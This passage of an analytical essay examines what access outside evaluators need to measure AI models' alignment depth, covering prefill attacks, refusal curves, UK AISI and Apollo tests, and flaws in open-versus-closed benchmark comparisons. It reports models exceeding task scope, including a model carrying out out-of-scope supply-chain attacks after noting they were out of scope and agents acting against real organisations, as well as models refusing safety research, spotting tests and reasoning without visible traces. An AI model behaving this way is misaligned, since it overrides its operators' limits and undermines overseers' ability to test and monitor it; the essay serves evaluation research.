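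O'Neil says auditors can use historical data to see how a system treated actual people, instead of guessing at inputs. She gets these data from companies or through regulators who insist on them. An outside evaluator of a chatbot has no comparable records, since the developer holds the conversations. OpenAI can do what O'Neil recommends, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests based on difficult examples from real use. Her method therefore also needs privileged access, though to records instead of weights. Even complete records would contain no prefilled answers if the model has never accepted prefills.

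She agrees that a black-box audit can't examine a system's components separately, but she thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, not where. That is reasonable for measuring how often a product gives harmful answers. But alignment depth is a property of the model alone, so an evaluator measuring it has to separate the model from its filters.

Casper and colleagues also warn that a system can pass statistical tests while its underlying reasoning is flawed. O'Neil replies that the reasoning doesn't matter as long as the system consistently passes a good set of tests. Shallow alignment is a hard case for this view. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused almost every plain request, but 42% of its continuations were harmful after five prefilled tokens. Tests that included prefills would have caught this without access to the model's internals. O'Neil's principle therefore holds if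 evaluators can send the necessary inputs, but the newest Claude models reject prefills.

O'Neil considers most explanations of how algorithms work to be nonsense and thinks auditors who also repair faults have a conflict of interest. These remaining disagreements matter less here because a refusal curve neither explains a model's behaviour nor repairs it. An evaluator may therefore need much less than the weights to measure alignment depth, but more than most public APIs now allow.

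### What each form of access makes possible

A developer can grant many kinds of access between the public API and a copy of the weights:

| Special access | What an evaluator could measure | What would stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Filters switched off | How often the model itself refuses | Behaviour after a supplied harmful beginning |
| A version without refusal training | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | How much training it takes to remove refusals |
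| Prefill restored | The refusal curve | Resistance to further training |
| Probabilities for every token along a supplied text | Divergence by position, if the developer also provides a comparison model | Resistance to further training |
| Fine-tuning without screening | How much training it takes to remove refusals | Divergence by position |
| Remote experiments on the weights | All three yardsticks, if the base model is included | A copy to check the results on |
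| Retired models kept available | Whatever those models' controls allow | Behaviour of current models |

Several forms of privileged access are far more useful together. If a developer restores prefill but leaves an output filter on, the evaluator may mistake a blocked continuation for a recovery by the model. The results of fine-tuning without screening are also easier to interpret if the evaluator knows how the provider trains.

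Anthropic tests for dangerous capabilities with "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no refusal training, because refusals can hide what a model knows. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, but 90% if every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer counted as correct. The expert baseline was 80%, so whether the model is above or below it depends on how refusals are counted. A helpful-only version would help to estimate the model's true score.

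Such a version could also serve as the comparison model for measuring divergence. With full probabilities from both versions, an evaluator could run them along the same prepared answer y and calculate, at each position k,

$$D_{KL}\big(\pi_{released}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \parallel \pi_{helpful}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Comparing the released model with a helpful-only version might isolate the effect of safety training better than comparing it with the base model, which also lacks all the training in how to hold a conversation. But if the developer made the helpful-only version by training the refusals out of the released model, the divergence would include any side effects of that extra training. A helpful-only version could also write the harmful beginnings for a refusal curve, in a style much closer to the tested model's than that of another company's model.

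Running experiments remotely is the closest evaluators can come to having the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access," which lets evaluators run any procedure on a model but not copy its parameters. In one proposed design, evaluators develop a test with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submit it to run on the real ones.

Casper and colleagues note that sharing a small part of the weights would probably do little harm, but that certain results calculated from the weights could allow someone to reconstruct them, even if the developer never shares the weights themselves. They suggest that developers should be able to object to particular requests and have the objections adjudicated. Designing an interface flexible and secure enough for rigorous audits remains an open research problem. The alternative is to bring evaluators to the developer's premises,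 much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites.

Access to retired models would be the smallest concession, but it would protect existing research. Once a model is retired, nobody outside the company can check an earlier result or run an improved test on it. For example, the scheduled retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 removes one of the last Claude models that reportedly accepted a prefill. With access to retired models, researchers could learn whether refusal curves improved from one generation to the next, though not whether the improvement continued.

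### Tests with the classifiers off

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the test, which took place entirely in a simulation. UK AISI gave the model a security task with a limited scope and recorded whether it attacked software outside that scope. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 had a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, so its result is weaker evidence.

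Some of these attacks may have resulted from unclear permission. Astra often asked before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. But it occasionally completed an attack even after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. In some runs, Astra noted in its reasoning that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. According to UK AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

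With the classifiers off, UK AISI could observe model behavior that the classifiers might otherwise have blocked. The 29.2% is therefore a measure of model-level robustness, based on how often Astra exceeded its instructions during a long task. It doesn't measure alignment depth, a different kind of robustness that concerns whether the model can recover after a harmful beginning. It also doesn't measure how many of these attacks OpenAI's product would have stopped.

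This kind of access also lets evaluators measure capability. In December 2026, UK AISI published a test in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both with safeguards disabled, had to take over a well-defended simulated company network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168. A misconfigured router made the task easier than UK AISI had intended, and no human defenders were present. The result shows what the two Astra models can do without safeguards, but doesn't show how firmly either would refuse a criminal's request.

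OpenAI similarly removes its production safeguards when it runs jailbreak evaluations, which use prompts written to get around a model's refusals, so that the results describe the model alone. One evaluation uses a fixed set of prompts, half of them from an attacking model that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training. OpenAI reports high refusal rates for Astra and lower ones for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, but cautions that the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. The comparison therefore favours Astra. In another evaluation, an attacker adapts to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts. Astra also improved on its predecessors in this evaluation.

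Testing without filters carries its own risks. In another cyber exercise, UK AISI ran the same challenge 122 times across several models, with live internet access, and found that in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions, 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says UK AISI had disabled the cyber classifiers on OpenAI's model to measure its underlying capability, and CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying that this was standard in its cyber testing. Such incidents give developers a reason to demand secure test environments before they grant access, but less reason to refuse prefill or token probabilities for text-only tests, in which the model has no tools.

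### Prefill results from inside Anthropic

Anthropic first removed prefill from its public API with Claude Opus 4.6, but its own testers kept it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes an automated audit in which a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 investigated the model's behavior. This auditor could play the user, simulate tools, write parts of Opus 4.6's answers and rewind a conversation to try something else. Anthropic ran about 2,400 investigations per model, and the auditor also scored the transcripts.

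Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of prefill. In a partial-turn prefill, the auditor writes the beginning of an answer and the model continues it, which is what a refusal curve requires. In a full-turn prefill, the auditor inserts complete harmful messages in the model's voice, and the model then starts a new turn. Anthropic describes partial-turn prefill as more powerful, but reports a susceptibility score only for full-turn prefill. Opus 4.6 did slightly better on that score than Opus 4.5.

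Because customers can't use partial-turn prefill on Opus 4.6, Anthropic's scoring instructions stated that behaviour after such a prefill was not an opportunity for real-world misuse and should not count towards many of the criteria. That is reasonable if the scores are meant to predict what customers can do with the product, but it leaves out the most relevant evidence about alignment depth. Outsiders can probably repeat the full-turn test, but not a partial-turn one.

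Anthropic may not have had enough data for a refusal curve. It kept partial-turn prefill because the technique could help the auditor get the model to describe itself, and it told the auditor to use prefill less than in past audits. But the card shows that the restriction applies to the public interface and that the underlying model can still continue a prefilled answer. Anthropic could therefore measure a refusal curve for Opus 4.6, or let a selected evaluator do so, without reopening prefill to customers.

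The same audit also found that Opus 4.6 was more likely to comply with harmful requests when Anthropic turned off extended thinking or set the effort level to low. If such a curve were measured without reasoning, it might therefore make the model look less robust than it is in its usual mode.

### How much time, and who publishes?

Evaluators with privileged access often have little time for testing. UK AISI had three working days to test whether an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage. The model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5.

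Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, received early versions of Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often said it suspected it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it would need substantial further experiments to learn much, and gave no formal assessment.

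More access doesn't by itself solve the problem of models identifying tests. When UK AISI asked Opus 4.6 about a single conversation, the model identified it as an evaluation 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. If a model refuses more firmly in conversations it identifies as tests, evaluations with its filters switched off or prefill restored would still overstate its safety.

Special access can also have gaps. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, UK AISI examined how easily others could monitor the model's reasoning, and it could read at least some of the raw reasoning. However, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it expected from the API were missing on long simulated cyber tasks, and it could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. It estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a human 30.9 minutes without writing out any reasoning, compared with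 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with this ability might also decide to refuse before it writes anything, and an evaluator who could read all its reasoning would still find no trace of that decision.

The publisher of the results varied:

| Test | Special access | Who published the findings |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, attacks outside the permitted scope by GPT-6 Astra | Pre-release model, cyber classifiers off | UK AISI |
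| UK AISI, monitoring of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning | Pre-release model, some raw reasoning | OpenAI, in its system card |
| UK AISI, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Early snapshot | Anthropic, in its system card |
| Apollo Research, misalignment in Claude Opus 4.6 | Two early versions | Anthropic, in its system card |
| US CAISI, security of ChatGPT Agent | Early access to the product | OpenAI, on its website |

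UK AISI published the results on unsanctioned attacks itself on 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI began to release Astra. A developer that publishes an outside evaluator's findings does not necessarily rewrite them. Anthropic's card quotes UK AISI's conclusions and limitations at length, and Apollo co-wrote the summary of its inconclusive work. But readers of a system card still depend on the developer to include unfavourable results, and the card usually gives less detail than a full report by the evaluator would.

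The American case, from July 2025, shows how informal these arrangements can be. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with both governments' institutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team understand how the product worked. The team later found two security flaws in the released product and combined them with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time. The flaws concerned the product's security more than the model's refusals, and the work did not involve testing the weights.

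### Rules for everyone else

Researchers without such an agreement work under a developer's ordinary terms and can be suspended for sending the requests a safety test requires. OpenAI had already flagged the Canadian researchers' account over a few benchmark questions. A university with a shared gateway could tell Anthropic which group sent each request, so that every other group need not lose access because of one group's safety tests.

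Some of the newest terms also make independent work less private and harder to repeat. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 unless it expressly authorises an exception, so evaluators normally can't keep their test requests from the developer. Hidden reasoning from these models can be reused only in the account that produced it or a linked one, so another research group can't resume a saved conversation with the original reasoning intact.

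Evaluators with privileged access face different constraints, chiefly confidentiality. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, where contracts forbid auditors to disclose sensitive information and rules limit their conflicts of interest. They suggest that such safeguards could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level developers already accept from their own employees. Confidentiality need not cover the auditors' methods. They argue that readers can't properly interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditors had and what they did with it.

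Some researchers have proposed a "safe harbour" for good-faith safety research. Developers would promise not to sue people who follow agreed rules on testing and disclosure, or suspend their accounts. This would remove a deterrent to testing refusals with harmful requests. It would not restore access to prefill, log-probabilities or fine-tuning, so researchers could still lack the controls they need to test a model.

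Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either to judge compliance when a developer's documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Act does not name prefill, token probabilities or fine-tuning, but its wording seems broad enough to cover them. It gives independent researchers no right to this access unless the Commission appoints them.

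## How do interface restrictions shape published comparisons?

Most published comparisons of open and closed models rely on the access that any customer can get. Researchers can run almost any test on an open-weight model, but only the tests that the API allows on a closed one. A difference in scores can come from the models, their interfaces or the filters around them.

Three studies from February 2026 cover different sets of models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* tested 50 open-weight models and no closed ones. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) ranked 24 open-weight and closed models on how they behave under pressure not to be honest or cautious, for example when a user wants praise for a failing business plan. In *DeepSight*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a testing toolkit and used it on 14 text models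 and 13 that also handle images. The table also includes the study in which Li and colleagues tried prefilling commercial services.

| Study | Closed models | Open-weight models | Controls used | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, February 2026 | 0 | 50 | Prefill | None around the models |
| Petrova and Burden, February 2026 | 11 | 13 | Conversations, some with simulated tools; method of prefilling not stated | Not reported |
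| *DeepSight*, text, February 2026 | 5 | 9 | Ordinary requests | Possible on the closed models' APIs |
| *DeepSight*, images, February 2026 | 5 | 8 | Requests with images | Possible on the closed models' APIs |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | 6 | 32 run locally, plus DeepSeek V3.2 through its API | Prefill, or the nearest thing each API accepted | Possible on the commercial APIs |

### Fifty models and no closed ones

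Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine used 179 clearly harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They tried 23 prefill strategies with five versions of each, or 115 attempts per request. They counted an attempt as successful only if two automated judges agreed that the answer gave substantial help.

When a request counted as a success if any of 115 attempts worked, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly every model, and often above 95%. Attempts still succeeded on 75% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the large recent models. The best single strategy, with five attempts per request, succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for four other models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones from the same family.

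The researchers also sent every request 115 times without a prefill to separate the effect of prefilling from that of repeated attempts. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests in this control, so prefilling can have added at most 17 percentage points to its result. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused most consistently without a prefill, so prefilling accounts for much more of their vulnerability.

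Struppek and colleagues chose open-weight models because anyone who runs one can write the start of its answer (a prefill) and remove any filter. That is a good reason to study them, but the results cannot show that closed models are more robust. If attacks with prefills succeeded 95% of the time on an open model and plain requests succeeded 2% of the time on a closed one, the two rates would come from different tests.

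### Why two comparisons disagree

Petrova and Burden report a clear advantage for closed models, which averaged 4.05 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for open ones. *DeepSight* reports almost no advantage on text safety, with average safety rates of 0.7262 for closed models and 0.7162 for open ones. The gap was wider with images, where closed models averaged 0.6000 and open ones 0.5450.

The two studies measured different things. Petrova and Burden wrote or generated 904 scenarios, many of which add pressure over several turns if the model resists at first. More than a quarter of the scenarios concern manipulation, where closed models averaged 4.32 and the models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral averaged 2.93. The text average in *DeepSight* comes from existing benchmarks. Most of these test responses to harmful material, but two, HaluEval and MedHallu, test for hallucination (false statements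 presented as fact). Scores on Petrova and Burden's own scenarios about harmful content also differed little between models, with an average of 4.65 and a low of 3.79.

Tests with the same name can also give conflicting results. Anthropic's models averaged 4.73 out of 5 on Petrova and Burden's manipulation scenarios, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a safety rate of only 4.4% on the manipulation test in *DeepSight*, compared with 33.3% for GPT-4o.

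The results of a comparison between closed and open-weight models depend as much on the choice of models as on the choice of questions. Three Claude models and two GPT-5 models take the top five places in Petrova and Burden's ranking, with scores from 4.28 to 4.66. The other six closed models average 3.73, slightly below each of the four best open-weight models, which score between 3.77 and 3.82. The open-weight group also includes several small models, and the general alignment factor that Petrova and Burden extracted from the scores correlated at 0.72 with an index of capability. Part of the gap between the two groups may therefore reflect differences in capability.

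*DeepSight* includes only five closed text models, and two of them are "flash" versions built for speed and low cost. On MASK, a separate honesty test in the same study, the two flash models averaged 0.38 and the other three averaged 0.57. With a group this small, one model scoring 0.10 higher would raise the closed average by 0.02, twice the reported gap on text safety.

GPT-OSS 120B shows that the label "open" predicts little. OpenAI published its weights, yet it ranked seventh of 24, ahead of five closed models. Petrova and Burden appear to have counted it as closed, because their scores match the published averages only with it in that group. Moving it to the open group changes the averages to 4.07 and 3.44, so the apparent mistake barely affects the result. How safe the model appears depends much more on the test. Li and colleagues ranked it among the three safest of their 32 local models,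 while Struppek and colleagues bypassed GPT-OSS's safeguards on more than 90% of requests, using one strategy with the model's reasoning left empty.

Petrova and Burden suggest the gap likely reflects greater investment in alignment training and red-teaming at the major companies. It may, but filters on the commercial APIs could also have contributed, and the paper gives no information for judging how much.

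### Models that drop out

When a developer removes an interface feature, studies that depend on it cannot include that developer's newest models. The clearest published example is *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, whose log-probability findings for closed models are limited to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two of OpenAI's older products.

That case also shows how old models can come to represent current ones. At the end of 2026, a researcher who wanted to draw a refusal curve for Claude would probably have to use Haiku 4.5 or Opus 4.5. If the paper called it Claude's curve, readers might apply it to Opus 5.5. None of the four studies in the table makes this substitution for prefill, because three tested Claude models before or around the time Anthropic began to remove prefill and the fourth tested no closed models.

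Scoring a model that was not actually tested can also distort an average. Li and colleagues report that 40.6% of responses from commercial services were harmful when they added a passage to AdvBench requests. This average has eight entries, two of them for DeepSeek V3.2. Counting DeepSeek once, using only the result from its prefix feature, lowers the average to 33.1%. Excluding OpenAI's two models, which may never have received a real prefill, raises it to 46.0%.

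### Blocked requests that count as safe

Li and colleagues calculate the attack success rate by dividing the number of unsafe responses by the number of unsafe prompts. Grok 4.1 Fast's separate safeguard returned errors for some requests. Unless Li and colleagues excluded those requests, this calculation counted each one as a safe answer.

Requests that end in errors could greatly affect the measured rate. Grok's 7.31% on AdvBench with the added passage corresponds to 38 harmful responses to 520 requests. If, hypothetically, 260 of those requests had ended in errors, 14.6% of Grok's actual responses would have been harmful. If the model would also have complied with every blocked request, its rate without the blocking would have been 57.3%.

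Blocks can lower a score as well as raise it. *DeepSight* also measures how often models refuse harmless requests, and a filter that blocked such a request would make the model look overcautious. Petrova and Burden's top grade requires an answer to be helpful as well as appropriate, so a judge might mark down an empty response. Whether blocks raise or lower a score depends on what the benchmark rewards, so researchers can't correct for the error without knowing how many requests were blocked.

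### Unequal conditions for open and closed models

Li and colleagues ran their 32 open-weight models on their own servers and reached the commercial ones through APIs. The software in *DeepSight* divides models the same way. Open-weight models are therefore tested without the filters that a commercial service may add. A company that builds a product on an open-weight model can add its own filter, but these comparisons do not measure such products.

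In *DeepSight*, this imbalance probably favours closed models on tests of harmful requests. It is unlikely to help them on the hallucination tests and could lower their scores if a filter blocked a harmless medical question. The small overall gap therefore doesn't establish that the models themselves are equally safe.

The form of a test can also change from one model to the next. Li and colleagues list their results for commercial services in one column under the name of a single attack, although some of the services may never have continued the supplied text.

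Petrova and Burden include "prefill attacks" among their 37 behaviours and score all 24 models on them, but don't explain how the prefill reached each model. Their only complete example scenario, about flattery, contains only user messages. If the prefill scenarios have the same format, they test whether a model resists text in the user's turn, which is a much weaker test than placing the same text in the model's own answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.36 on prefill attacks and 4.66 overall.

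A good overall score cannot replace a missing prefill-attack test. In Petrova and Burden's analysis, the general alignment factor correlated at 0.493 with performance on prefill attacks, so it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in that performance between models. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the analysis covered 24 models and 37 behaviours.

### When the tested model disappears

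Researchers can download an open-weight model years later and check an old result. For a closed model, they need the developer to keep serving the same snapshot. The table traces some of the models used in the studies discussed so far:

| Model | Studies | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Jones and colleagues | Retired 19 February 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | *Any-Depth Alignment*; Petrova and Burden | Retired 15 June 2026 |
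| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Petrova and Burden; *DeepSight*; Li and colleagues | Retirement scheduled for 30 November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Wang and colleagues; Petrova and Burden | Active in mid-November 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Petrova and Burden; *DeepSight* | Shutdown planned for 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 models | Several | Unconfirmed |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model (*Model deprecations*, 2026). Opus 4.5 had no retirement date in mid-November, so it should remain available until at least mid-January 2027. These dates apply to platforms Anthropic operates. Amazon sets its own dates for Bedrock, as does Google for the version of Claude it manages, so a retired model may remain available there longer.

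In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Sonnet 4 recovered when researchers added a second assistant message, but it is still unclear whether role markers caused the recovery. Ordinary customers of Anthropic's API can no longer use Sonnet 4, so they cannot run the experiment that might settle the question. Researchers can request continued access through Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, though the announcement does not mention whether prefill would still work.

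Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model takes away researchers' access for "ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to preserving the weights of its models and hopes to make past models publicly available again. Until it does, a mistake in a comparison's results for a retired closed model may be impossible to correct, though anyone can still correct the results for the open models. If the researchers saved every answer, others can rescore them with a better judge, but they can't try a new prefill on the retired model.

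A provider can remove a setting from a model it still offers. Version 2026-10-21 of Anthropic's API rejects temperature, top-p and top-k for every model, including older ones that used to accept them. Someone repeating an experiment on Haiku 4.5 at a particular temperature therefore has to use an earlier version of the API. Anthropic's programming libraries began using the new version by default in October 2026, so updating a library could break an old test.

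A developer can also retire the model that a study uses as a judge. Petrova and Burden plan to add new models to a public leaderboard whose existing scores came from Claude Opus 4.5. On about 450 transcripts, Opus 4.5 gave an average score of 4.06, while GPT-5.2 gave 3.43 and Gemini 3 Pro gave 4.15. The judges ranked the answers fairly similarly, but switching from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.2 could lower a new model's score by 0.63, almost the entire gap between open and closed models. Struppek and colleagues avoided this problem by using two open-weight judges.

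### When removing a control makes a product safer

A developer could reply that its model deserves a better score after prefill is removed, because customers can no longer use prefill to get past a refusal. Li and colleagues support this view, describing user-defined prefixes and text-completion interfaces as significant security vulnerabilities and calling for safeguards. But a developer that follows their advice by removing prefill also makes their experiment impossible to repeat on its models.

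Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of plain requests and 60% of prefilled ones. If the API starts rejecting prefills, only the plain requests still work, and 2% of them get harmful answers. The product is now safer against this form of misuse, and a system-level score should improve.

The weights have not changed, so the model-level result for prefilled answers is still 60%. That number matters if the developer offers the model through another interface that allows prefill. The improvement also doesn't show whether the model could recover from a harmful answer it began itself, or whether the product resists other attacks, which need only ordinary messages.

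A system-level comparison can reasonably treat open and closed models differently. Anyone with an open-weight model can prefill its answers, so its score should include prefills, while a closed product's score should include only what its API permits. A model-level comparison should use the same prefills on both kinds of model, or leave a gap where the developer doesn't allow them. A table that mixes the two approaches in one column can't be used for either comparison.

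### What a fair comparison reports

Readers need enough information to tell a difference between models from a difference between tests. Petrova and Burden's study is a useful example because its authors documented their scenarios and judge with unusual care, but recorded little about how they reached the models:

| What to report | Petrova and Burden |
|---|---|
| Exact snapshot of each model and dates of testing | Gives names such as "Claude 4.5 Sonnet", without snapshots or dates |
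| Access used for each model, including the API version | Describes the closed models as API models; does not explain how prefills reached them |
| Errors and blocks, counted separately from refusals | Not reported |
| Filters switched on or off | Not reported |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Not reported |
| Judge and scoring rules | Names the judge and publishes the rubric |
| Models that could not take a test | Marks none; all 24 have scores for all 37 behaviours |

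The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with human raters' scores on 50 transcripts. But the judge and the raters often disagreed about which problems an answer contained, so the scores are more reliable than the reasons behind them. Petrova and Burden also publish the scenarios and individual scores, so others can repeat the test on any model that is still available.

With these details, the ranking is reasonable evidence of how the tested services behaved around the start of 2026. It is weaker evidence that alignment training explains the differences between them, because nobody can separate out the effect of filters or settings that the paper doesn't describe. The prefill scores need the most additional information. If the text was placed in the user's message for some of the 24 models and in the model's own answer for others, the study should report two separate tests and leave a model's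 score blank for any test it wasn't given.
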